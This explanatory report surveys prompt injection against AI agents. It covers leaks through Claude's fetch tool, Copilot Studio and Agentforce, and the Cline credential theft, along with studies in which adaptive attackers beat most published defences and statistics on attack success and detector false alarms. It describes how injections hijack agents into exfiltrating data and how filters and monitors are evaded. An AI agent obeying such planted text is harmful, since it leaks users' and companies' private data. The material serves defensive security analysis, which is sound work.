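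In July 2026, Ayush Paul found a gap in the tool Claude's chat assistant uses to fetch web pages (Willison, 2026, *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*). Anthropic had limited the tool to addresses the user had typed or Claude's search tool had returned, which stopped an attacker from getting Claude to put private details into a new address and open it. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had fetched, and a site's owner can see which links a visitor opens. Paul learned a user's name, home city and employer from the links Claude opened on his site.

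The gap in Snowflake's agent was in a list of commands that its makers considered safe. A single command on such a list can have many uses, some of them harmful.

The attack on Cline, a programming agent, went furthest. Cline's developers used an AI bot to sort bug reports. According to AgentWiki's *Lethal Trifecta*, an injection in the title of one report led to the theft of Cline's publishing credentials and then to the release of a malicious version. The bot shared a cache, a store of files kept for reuse, with the release process, so strangers who could write to the bot had a path into a system that should have been closed to them.

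### Closing a gap in a rule

Anthropic closed the gap in its fetch tool by removing the tool's ability to follow links. The tool used to accept any address that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that was linked from a fetched page. It now accepts only addresses typed by the user or returned by a search, and no text on a web page can make it open any other. A programmer can read and test this rule and be confident that it blocks this particular route of attack.

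Anthropic could instead have trained Claude to be suspicious of pages like Paul's. As with SecAlign, that would have made the attack less likely to work without ruling it out. Schulhoff contrasts this with fixing software: "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". He adds that a programmer who fixes a bug can be 99.99% sure it is fixed, though the number is a figure of speech.

A precise fix blocks only the route someone has found. The fetch tool's original rule also looked complete until Paul noticed the links. And permitting a whole domain can be too broad, since the Cowork user and the thief both used Anthropic's interface.

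Companies also have to make the repair. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) cites PromptArmor's researchers as saying that the same flaw was found in Claude Code in October 2025, and that Anthropic acknowledged it without fixing it. Three months later the flaw was in Cowork, a new product. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic then began updating the sealed environment Cowork runs in.

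An attacker can exploit a gap in a rule on every attempt until someone closes it, whereas a model may refuse some of the time. Better-trained models are therefore still useful even with an allowlist in place. In the Antigravity, Cowork and fetch-tool cases, the attacker had to fool the model as well as find a gap in the rule.

### What strict limits take away

The main objection to this approach is that it removes much of what people want agents for. Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that few people appreciate how restrictive the trifecta is. A useful assistant reads a customer's email, looks up their records and replies, which already combines all three parts of the trifecta.

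AutoDojo shows that the restriction is most severe on tasks where the user leaves the choice of actions to a document. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves open. A user who asks to change an address and supplies the new one has specified everything, while one who says "do everything on my to-do list" has let the list determine the actions. Attacks on undefended agents succeeded most often on this second kind of task. Progent and DRIFT, two systems that restrict tool calls, did much better against these attacks, partly because they often allowed only tools that read. An agent limited to reading can't be tricked into making a payment, but it also can't pay a bill that the user put on the list.

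On a set of more open-ended tasks in programming, shopping and daily life, GPT-4o-mini completed an average of 47% without a defence and 7% with Progent. With ROPE, which tracks where values come from as CaMeL does, it completed 43%, and adapted attacks succeeded no more than 4.4% of the time in any of the three areas. Ma and several colleagues also created ROPE, so these figures need confirmation from researchers with no stake in it. If they hold up, much of the drop in completed tasks comes from particular designs and is not an unavoidable result of strict limits.

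The AssetOpsBench results suggest that stronger models also lose less, probably because their plans anticipate more. But no planner can list the steps of a task that depends entirely on a document it is not allowed to see. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

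People who want a general assistant anyway will keep the limits on only as long as they can tolerate them. OpenAI lets eligible personal users turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, and they will be most tempted to do so when a task needs the live web or an outside app.

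## How defences are tested and how rare failure must be

Strict limits make an agent less useful, so developers have good reason to ask whether a less restrictive fix is good enough. People can disagree about this even when discussing the same defence, because some trust static tests while others count only adaptive ones. They also differ over how much failure to accept. Some security specialists regard blocking 99% of attacks as a failure, though it would be a good result in many other fields.

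### Twelve defences retested

*The Attacker Moves Second*, released in October 2025 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, argues for adaptive testing. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences, choosing for each the kind of attack they thought most likely to succeed. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

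In every attack, the attacker repeatedly tried a text, judged how close it came to working, and used the more promising attempts to produce the next ones. The study used four kinds of attacker. Gradient-based attackers calculate from a model's internal numbers which changes to a text would help, though Nasr and colleagues still consider them unreliable against language models. Reinforcement-learning attackers are models that improve through rewards for successful attempts. Search-based attackers use a language model to rewrite a pool of earlier attempts. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

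The defences fell into four classes: prompt wording, training, filters and secret knowledge. A secret-knowledge defence relies on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel, for example, prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring a document. If the model fails, the document presumably interfered, so the software treats the document as an attack. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the user's request probably didn't cause it.

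| Class | Defence | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt wording | Sandwich defence | 21% | 95% |
| Training | StruQ | Near zero | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
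| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Near zero | Every case tested |

For StruQ, MetaSecAlign (a version of SecAlign for agents) and Data Sentinel, the static column gives the developers' own results. The other rows come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. For those rows and for MetaSecAlign, an adaptive attack counted as successful if any of up to 800 attempts at a scenario worked. The remaining two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against jailbreaks. RPO adds optimised wording to the prompt, while Circuit Breakers relies on training. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers.

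Nasr and colleagues report that 30% of static attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without any defence and 28% with spotlighting, so spotlighting made little difference even before the attacker adapted. They also report only 1% of static attacks succeeding, but that result came from adding spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections.

### Exceptions to the headline figure

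Nasr and colleagues reported attack success rates above 90% against most of the defences they tested. PIGuard was the clearest exception, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

The choice of model made a bigger difference. When the agent was GPT-5 Mini, no static attack succeeded, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence. With a defence, its success rate ranged from 47% with spotlighting to 81% with the Protect AI filter. Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based defences offer no improvement over the undefended model, but the fall from 75% to 47% suggests that spotlighting gave GPT-5 Mini some protection. They expect a larger budget would also produce a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this, and their search results varied a lot from run to run.

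The human contestants beat all forty of their challenges. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, the people collectively succeeded in all of them and the program in 69%. That comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them might try a scenario that the program attacked once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two.

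Most individual attempts in the contest still failed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. A skilled crowd can beat MELON, but the defence could reasonably satisfy someone who expects a few clumsy attacks a year.

### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers had made the same mistake with image classifiers, programs that label the contents of a picture. In the early 2010s they found that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. Many teams published defences, some at leading conferences, and other researchers soon broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting altered pictures. Carlini also co-led the 2025 study.

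Training an image classifier on a fixed set of altered pictures didn't help for long. Classifiers gained real resistance only when developers generated new attacks against them throughout training, and only to the kinds of attack included. OpenAI and Google now apply the same principle when they use automated attackers in training.

With pictures, a short program could find working attacks more reliably than any person, but in 2025 nobody had an equally dependable program for text. A text defence could therefore survive every automated attack available and still fall to a patient person. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues say that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust.

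### Whether the attackers had too much help

Some of the attackers in the study had advantages that a criminal might lack. The search program received the detectors' confidence scores, which showed whether a rewrite was getting closer to passing. The researchers also set no realistic limit on computing power. A stranger who plants text in an email usually gets no scores and may never learn whether the agent read it.

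Nasr and colleagues answer with a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. A cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, because designs leak and only the key is easy to replace. By the same reasoning, a defence against injection should hold against someone who has read its documentation. Anyone can download three of the four filters in the study and privately check the scores they give.

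The results suggest that keeping a defence secret adds little protection. In one set of tests on MELON with Llama 3.3 70B, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% when the attacker knew about it. Contestants who were not told that a defence might be in place, and who saw only what the agent was doing, still produced 123 successful injections against filters in the strictest setting.

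The objection about budgets is also weaker than it appears. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts before the first success was 14 against spotlighting and 46 against PIGuard, excluding scenarios where the attack never worked. An ordinary programmer could make that many attempts. The reinforcement-learning attacks needed much more preparation, including 32 practice sessions for each case.

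The objection is valid if 90% is read as a forecast, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence could be beaten, not how hard it was to beat. Anthropic cites the study in its September system card, but gives a similar warning about the results of its own adaptive test.

Nasr and colleagues end their study hoping that better testing will lead to reliable defences. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, did not share this optimism, given how completely the defences had failed. The study left out CaMeL and similar designs, because the fixed plans in those designs would have stopped the attack in most of the chosen scenarios.

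Narisetty and colleagues argue that such designs need equally hard tests. They propose an attacker who knows the policy and tries to forge the labels recording where text came from, or to trick the user into approving an action. In June 2026 they wrote that nobody yet knew how the designs would do. Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo has since partly tested CaMeL, but its attacker could rewrite each injection only six times.

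### Other ways a test can mislead

A static test can also be too narrow. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, point out that the developers of StruQ and SecAlign had mainly tested whether an injection could make a model print one set phrase. Jia and Shao's team retested both defences with many kinds of injected task, such as correcting grammar or identifying spam, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the model did the attacker's task.

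A standard gradient-based attack scored 0.80 against StruQ and 0.24 against SecAlign. Adapting it to each defence raised the scores to 1.00 and 0.46. These figures come from only 50 cases. Adaptation didn't help a simpler, handwritten attack on SecAlign, which scored 0.06 in its standard form and 0.04 after adaptation.

A handwritten attack that was not adapted to GPT-4o mini scored 0.68 against it on one benchmark and 0.75 on another, even though OpenAI had trained the model with its instruction hierarchy. A varied static test can therefore be enough to expose a weak defence.

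Jia and colleagues found a similar problem in how developers measured their defences' effect on answer quality. StruQ's and SecAlign's developers had compared their models' answers with those of an older, weaker model and concluded that the defences did no harm. When Jia and colleagues compared the models directly with the undefended original, a judge model chose StruQ's answers 22% of the time and SecAlign's 36%, whereas answers of equal quality should be chosen about half the time.

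A detector's AUC (area under the curve) can also be misleading. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 1.00 is perfect. Attention Tracker had an AUC of 1.00 on a benchmark where it missed 69% of the attacks. The AUC measures only how well the detector ranks texts, not whether its alarm threshold is well placed. If every harmless text scores below 2 and every attack scores between 3 and 6, the ranking is perfect, but a detector that raises the alarm only above 5 misses every attack that scores 5 or less. On another benchmark, Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.92 but flagged 89% of the harmless texts.

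### The result depends on the attacker

An adaptive test is not necessarily a hard one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared each defence's worst result under static attacks with its worst under adaptive attacks. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the average of these worst results rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 points. Both increases are far smaller than most in the 2025 study, even though some of the defences were the same.

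The clearest evidence on the strength of attackers comes from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen cooperating agents shared notes and could make 320 attempts in total at each of 100 scenarios. The team varied the model behind the attacking agents, and the table gives the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded.

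| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

A developer who had only Gemini 3.8 Flash as an attacker would have reported that Argon resisted every attack. The table also shows how much better models have become at resisting attacks, since the same attackers succeeded against Kimi K3 almost every time.

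Kurakin and colleagues made the attacker's goals harmless. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session and the injection tries to make the agent record someone's blood pressure. This separates a model's ability to ignore a stranger's instructions from its reluctance to do damage, and it probably makes the attack easier than a theft would be. The researchers also turned off the separate safeguards around the Gemini models. The 34% therefore measures the model alone and is a poor guide to the risk in Google's products.

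The study also revises the 2025 finding that people were better attackers than programs. Kurakin and colleagues report that human contests now produce almost no attacks that work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Deep and colleagues also had success with an automated attacker, which got all three secrets out of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings on. It needed no more than ten rounds for Gemini and GPT-5.4.

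### Databases and bridges

People who agree on a defence's failure rate can still disagree about whether to use it. Willison (2025) wants a fix as reliable as parameterised queries are against SQL injection. He argues that if protection against SQL injection worked only 99% of the time, nothing people do online with SQL databases would be safe.

The Economist's September 2025 editorial *The “lethal trifecta”* recommends that AI developers think more like mechanical engineers. Victorian engineers couldn't be sure of the quality of their iron, so they built in extra strength, and many of their structures are still standing. Modern bridges have weight limits well below the load they can bear. On this view, a language model is an unreliable material, and developers should plan for its failures with margins and backups instead of waiting for a perfect version.

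Willison (2025) mostly agreed with this as a description of building software on language models, but not as an approach to security. For security, he called 99% "a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through. The iron in a bridge varies in quality, but nobody searches for the bridge's weakest point in order to overload it. A second beam makes a bridge safer if the two beams are unlikely to fail together, but an attacker can search for a text that gets past two filters at once.

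The Economist's practical advice is closer to Willison's than this suggests. It tells developers to avoid giving a system that needs secrets "the keys to the kingdom". A weight limit also restricts what goes onto the bridge without strengthening the iron, so it is more like limiting an agent's tools than improving a filter.

Schneier wrote in July 2026 that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader replied that the paper Schneier linked to was about jailbreaks and didn't prove this impossibility, and that a different kind of model might do better. On either account, some attacks will still succeed against agents deployed now.

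### What 99% means over many attempts

If a defence blocks each attempt with probability *b*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

*P* = 1 − *b*<sup>*n*</sup>

At 99% blocking, a hundred attempts give 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%.

| Share of attempts blocked | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
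| 99.9% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts below 5%, a defence must let through no more than about one attempt in 20,000. Large numbers of attempts are realistic. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, 8,648 in all, including some against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with 0.5% of attempts against it succeeding.

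### Where independence fails

The table can exaggerate the danger because real attempts are rarely independent. In the Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5 reported by The Decoder, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 shows the same thing. The automated attacker Shade made 200 attempts against the model in each of forty scenarios, and 0.56% of all attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed in every scenario, Shade would have broken about 27 scenarios, but it broke 13.

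The reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose half of a company's agents give way 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 1%, as in the first row of the table, but after 300 attempts an attacker has about a 50% chance of having broken a randomly chosen agent, and not 95%. More generally, if the success rate *p* varies between targets, the formula becomes an average over them:

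*P* = 1 − E[(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that, on any single jailbreak or mathematics problem, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, this chance usually shrank much more slowly, because a few problems had very low success rates. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models how success rates vary between targets with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. In that model, the share of targets still unbroken after *n* attempts eventually falls in proportion to *n*<sup>−α</sup>, where a smaller α means more targets that are very hard to break. A tester can use this to estimate the risk from thousands of attempts after making far fewer.

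Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker, because people and programs learn from their failures. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 1% success rate, would have a 14% chance of at least one success. Attackers in the ICML 2026 benchmark succeeded no more than 1% of the time on their first attempt, but reached up to 19% over fifteen rounds. Once an attacker has found a text that works, reusing it is also much more likely to succeed than the average attempt.

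### A million documents

A detector's false alarms matter as much as its misses when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents read a million documents, of which 100 contain an injection. A detector catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It catches 99 injections and misses one. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless documents, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore:

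99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

A person who spent a minute on each alarm would need about 168 hours, or more than four working weeks, to find the 99 injections. Automatically blocking every flagged document would block almost 10,000 legitimate ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about ten false alarms for each real one.

The proportion depends on how common attacks are. In the hireEZ collection, about one CV in 1,400 contained an explicit instruction to a model, so the same detector would raise about 14 false alarms for each such CV.

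Catching 99% is also optimistic. The best detector in Liu's comparison caught 82% of the injections in AgentDojo at a 1% false alarm rate, which would mean 18 misses in 100 instead of one. The estimate of one miss also assumes that the 100 injections are unrelated. If one attacker sends the same text a hundred times, the detector will probably catch nearly all the copies or miss nearly all of them.

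### Which uses can bear failure

The cost of a failure matters as much as its probability. If *n* is the number of attempts, *p* the share that succeed and *L* the loss from each success, the expected loss is *n* × *p* × *L*. Suppose an injection can make a shop's chatbot issue a £5 voucher, and 1% of a thousand attempts succeed. The shop loses £50. If an injection can make an accounting agent transfer £50,000, and each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, the expected loss from a thousand attempts is £5,000. That is a hundred times the shop's loss, even though attempts succeed a hundred times less often.

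By this reasoning, a 1% failure rate may be acceptable for a program that can only summarise public news or sort bug reports for a person to read, because the damage is small and someone can correct it. The same rate is much too high for an agent that can send out medical records, because nobody can take the records back, and time saved on other patients doesn't make up for the harm to one.

Operators can partly control how many attempts an attacker gets. If a service closes an account after three blocked attacks, an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time has only about a 3% chance of success per account. This works less well for email, where a new address costs almost nothing.

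The estimate of expected loss is also too low if an attacker can reuse a successful text. Someone who learns how to get one £5 voucher will ask for thousands more. The shop can guard against this with ordinary software that limits how many vouchers the chatbot may issue in a day. With a limit of 100 vouchers, or £500, a day, the shop knows the most it can lose before someone notices, even if its estimate of the attack success rate is badly wrong.

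## Why the same fixes return and how they shape deployment

Critics published the main objections to several of these fixes within weeks of prompt injection being named in September 2022. Four years later, people still propose the fixes and companies still buy them. No published survey appears to cover which fixes developers or security staff believe in, or where they got the belief. Researchers can point to documented examples of several influences that could keep people proposing and buying the fixes, but how many people each one persuades is conjecture.

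### Habits, courses and quick tests

David C blames habits carried over from web security, based on conversations with colleagues. The same habits appear in advice from 2026. In April, Capsule Security, a start-up that sells protection for agents, disclosed flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, which customers use to build their own agents. An injection typed into a public web form could make an agent email customer records to an outsider. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) lists "input sanitization", which web programmers use to handle special characters such as apostrophes, among the basic controls companies need. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) recommends filters that separate data from instructions.

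The advice has some value. In Capsule's test of Copilot Studio, the planted text was disguised as a system message, and software can neutralise such forged markers, but it can't remove every sentence that might steer the model. Both articles also recommend tighter permissions and limits on outgoing email, which work however an attacker phrases the injection. A reader with a background in web security may still start with the most familiar recommendation.

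Courses teach weak fixes to people who haven't seen the counterexamples, as DeepLearning.AI's did when it taught delimiters in 2023. The audience for such lessons keeps growing because building an agent no longer requires programming. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) warns about the product's no-code interface, which lets ordinary employees build agents. Tenable's researchers used a simple injection to make a Copilot Studio agent leak credit card data and book a trip for $0. Someone who builds an agent this way has probably not read the 2022 arguments about escaping and may reinvent the same weak fixes.

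A quick test will then seem to confirm them. Suppose a warning in the prompt still lets through 5% of injections. A developer who tries ten will see no failures about 60% of the time:

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

An attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts against the same agent will almost certainly succeed at least once. The developer tested honestly but stopped too early. Better models make such tests more misleading, because the latest ones refuse most handwritten injections with or without a warning. Unless the developer also tests without the warning, they will credit it for refusals that come from the model's training.

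### Offensive language and stolen data

Companies use the phrase "AI security" both for stopping a chatbot from producing hate speech, which is moderation, and for stopping an agent from giving away customer records. A moderation filter can miss data theft, as in Willison's example of the napalm recipe and the sales figures.

Schulhoff reports that in his team's studies, it was much easier to attack agents than to coax chatbots into revealing dangerous information. He thinks this is probably because a developer can tell a model never to discuss bombs, but can't tell an email agent never to send email. The agent has to send some messages and refuse to send others, and the right choice may depend on who asked, as in Siu and colleagues' memo test. A vendor's good results on hate speech are therefore weak evidence that its product will stop data theft.

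Schulhoff also sees no point in putting guardrails on a chatbot that has no tools or private data, because users can get the same harmful output from another model. A company may still want fewer racist replies from its own chatbot, and a filter can help with that. He grants that narrow filters may have some use, such as keeping a bot from discussing competitors. It is a mistake, though, to count such a filter as protection for an agent that can read the customer database.

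### The missing disaster

Engineers were slow to adopt defences against SQL injection, but breaches eventually gave them a strong reason to do so. In December 2025, Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection if it did not cause economic harm that made headlines. In May 2026 he wrote about an agent security disaster "that we still haven't seen", and in August he repeated a forecast that coding agents would suffer one that year. By early December 2026, no publicly reported prompt injection had caused a loss on that scale.

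There have been real victims. The Instagram takeovers affected thousands of people, although Willison thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection because the attackers simply asked for access. The malicious version of Cline only installed OpenClaw on users' computers, but the attacker could have done worse.

In an essay written before either case, Schulhoff gave two reasons for the lack of serious damage: companies had not deployed agents widely, and the agents were not yet very capable. Lenny's Newsletter's *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, which summarises an interview with him, adds luck as a third. The first two reasons have weakened since. Microsoft alone has more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Better-trained models and a lack of interest among criminals who have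 easier ways to steal may each explain part of the continued lack of serious damage.

That interest is growing. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target agents. Meanwhile, researchers have demonstrated attacks faster than most buyers could follow. Constantin (2026) counted four teams in *AI agent security* that broke agents in four different ways over ten days in July.

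Some losses may also go unnoticed, so the absence of known losses is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Microsoft found many real attempts to plant product recommendations in the memory of AI assistants, using links behind buttons that offer to summarise a page. In its example, a chief financial officer clicks such a button and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud providers, and the assistant favours the company that planted the recommendation. If the officer signs a bad contract as a result, nobody is likely to trace it to the button. In Capsule's Salesforce test, the employee who set off the leak saw no sign that data had left the company.

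### How companies come to buy guardrails

Schulhoff describes how he thinks a typical guardrail sale works, though he calls the example "somewhat speculative" and gives no sales figures. The head of security at a large company keeps hearing about prompt injection and calls a vendor. The vendor runs an automated attack tool against the company's models and shows that they will give customers bad advice or produce hate speech. Alarmed, the head of security asks what to do, the vendor offers a guardrail that supposedly catches almost every attack, and the company signs a large contract.

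He objects to the first half because the test is almost certain to find something. He says more than 2,000 automated attack systems exist and that nearly all of them work against any model or defence. That is an exaggeration for late 2026, since Kurakin and colleagues found that a weak attacker can fail completely against a strong model, Gemini 4 Argon. But it still fairly describes many tests of many models. The company also learns little about its own risk from a bad result, because getting a model to say something rude doesn't show whether an attacker can reach the payroll system.

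In the second half of the sale, the guardrail has usually passed only a static test, on prompts that people wrote to attack other models, so the buyer has not seen anyone try to get past the guardrail itself. Schulhoff adds that people in his contests didn't give up when they met a guardrail, even if it took them somewhat longer to get through. They were competing for prizes, so their persistence is a poor guide to how a casual criminal would behave.

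Several people in the industry told him that they doubted their own field's products. They complained about misleading tests and about filters that work mainly in English, although translating an attack is a well-known trick. He collected these anonymous remarks himself, and they can't show how common the doubts are.

Schulhoff has a commercial interest in his argument. He sells courses on attacking and securing AI systems, which he says have taught more than a thousand professionals, and his team offers private attack tests and advice. His essay recommends hiring an expert or retraining existing staff, and links to the course. Findings from people with no stake in his business support the technical part of his argument. Liu, for example, compared detectors and found that they performed much worse on unfamiliar data. The commercial part is still one insider's account, though it is partly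 consistent with Swept AI's study, which ended by recommending tools like the company's own.

He also tells most companies that they can relax, estimating that prompt injection and jailbreaks are no concern in 99% of cases. His 99% covers chatbots without tools, programs that answer questions from properly restricted databases, and agents that run code in a sandbox with no access to outside data. The figure is a guess, and the second category is too broad. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from files and email that its user may open, and EchoLeak still got data out of it, because Copilot had all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

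### The vendors' case for partial protection

Vendors can concede most of this criticism and still defend their products, and few now promise perfect protection. Microsoft says it blocks malicious instructions "at multiple points", so an attack that gets past one layer may fail at the next. Even Schulhoff considers monitoring, compliance and governance very useful.

The vendors disagree about what to monitor. Capsule uses small language models to judge each tool call before it runs, a design that the research firm Gartner calls a "guardian agent". Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat that judging an agent's intent "will sometimes work" but cannot always work. His company's software records what the agent does on the computer, such as which programs it starts, so there is a record of what happened even when the reason is unclear.

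Monitoring also helps with attacks that no single message reveals. Capsule describes attackers who spread an injection over several harmless-looking turns of a conversation. A filter that examines each turn separately will pass them all, but one that examines the whole conversation might detect where it is heading.

In Capsule's Copilot Studio test, Microsoft's safety system flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent sent the data anyway. Data loss prevention software, which scans outgoing data for confidential material, wasn't triggered because the agent used a permitted Outlook function. A month after that disclosure, Google told business customers that traffic from its new personal agent, Gemini Spark, would pass through a gateway enforcing data loss prevention. This gateway may work better than the software in Capsule's test, but buyers should find out how it treats emails the agent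 is allowed to send.

Monitoring can reduce the damage from a leak even when the alarm comes too late to save the first record. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, said his researchers found no limit on how many customer records the Salesforce agent would leak. With someone watching, a company might lose fifty records instead of its whole database. This is a good reason to pay for monitoring, although a daily cap on outgoing records would limit the loss without anyone having to watch.

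Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, told VentureBeat that layers of deterministic rules are fundamentally insufficient for agents. That is true of an agent that must answer strangers from private records. But VentureBeat's own advice on the Copilot Studio flaw includes restricting the agent's email to addresses inside the organisation. That rule would have stopped the demonstrated leak regardless of what the injection contained, though it also prevents the agent from writing to customers.

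Buyers have trouble judging these arguments because the people who publish warnings often sell protection against the threats they describe. Capsule announced its existence and $7 million in funding on the day it disclosed the flaws. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because of past hype, but calls one such report sobering. In that case, researchers at Zenity Labs copied a showcase agent built by the consultancy McKinsey and used a single email to make the copy send customer data to an attacker. Scepticism about vendors is healthy, but it also gives busy administrators a reason to ignore reports that may be right.

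### Normalization of deviance

Johann Rehberger, who later broke auto mode, explains the drift towards weaker oversight as "normalization of deviance", in which members of an organisation stop seeing departures from its own standards as departures. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this, but each shuttle came back safely, and engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

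In Rehberger's version, which Willison quotes at length, companies treat a model's output as reliable although they know it varies and an attacker may have influenced it. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they lower their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger writes that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security.

A small calculation shows how little a quiet period proves. Suppose a company gives even odds that its agent would obey a well-made injection, and that one document in 100,000 contains such an injection. The agent then reads 10,000 documents without trouble. If a vulnerable agent would always obey and the company would always notice, the chance that this agent is vulnerable is now:

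(0.5 × 0.99999<sup>10,000</sup>) / (0.5 × 0.99999<sup>10,000</sup> + 0.5) ≈ 47.5%

The company's estimate should fall by only two and a half points. The staff, however, see 10,000 successes in a row. The shuttle's engineers at least had damaged seals to inspect after each flight, but an agent that has never been attacked leaves no comparable evidence.

Individual users behave much as Rehberger would predict. Claude Code's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and many ordinary users switched the checks off. But fatigue can explain this without any change in what people consider safe. The public evidence about AI companies' internal decisions is much thinner than the NASA records and participant interviews Vaughan used. Rehberger's diagnosis is plausible, but nobody has tested it on AI companies against records and interviews like Vaughan's.

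Even critics of browser agents can be tempted to use them. In December 2025 Willison used Anthropic's browser agent to find a setting he had lost track of in his Cloudflare account. He remained deeply sceptical of such agents because of prompt injection, and watched this one "like a hawk". It found the setting in under two minutes, and he called the experience very positive. Few people would still watch that closely the fiftieth time they used such an agent.

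People can also relax a check after careful thought, rather than because nothing has gone wrong yet. Anthropic compared auto mode with human reviewers before making it the default. Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses it.

### Closing one route at a time

Companies are used to treating security flaws as separate bugs, each with a patch and a number from the CVE system, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Microsoft gave the Copilot Studio flaw the number CVE-2026-21520 and a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Capsule called assigning a CVE number highly unusual for a prompt injection in a platform for building agents. With a number, security teams know that a flaw exists and when to look for signs of past attacks. But people can also take it to mean that the problem ends with the patch. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure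 Vulnerability* (2026), names the flaw after the leak, which Microsoft could fix, rather than the injection that caused it.

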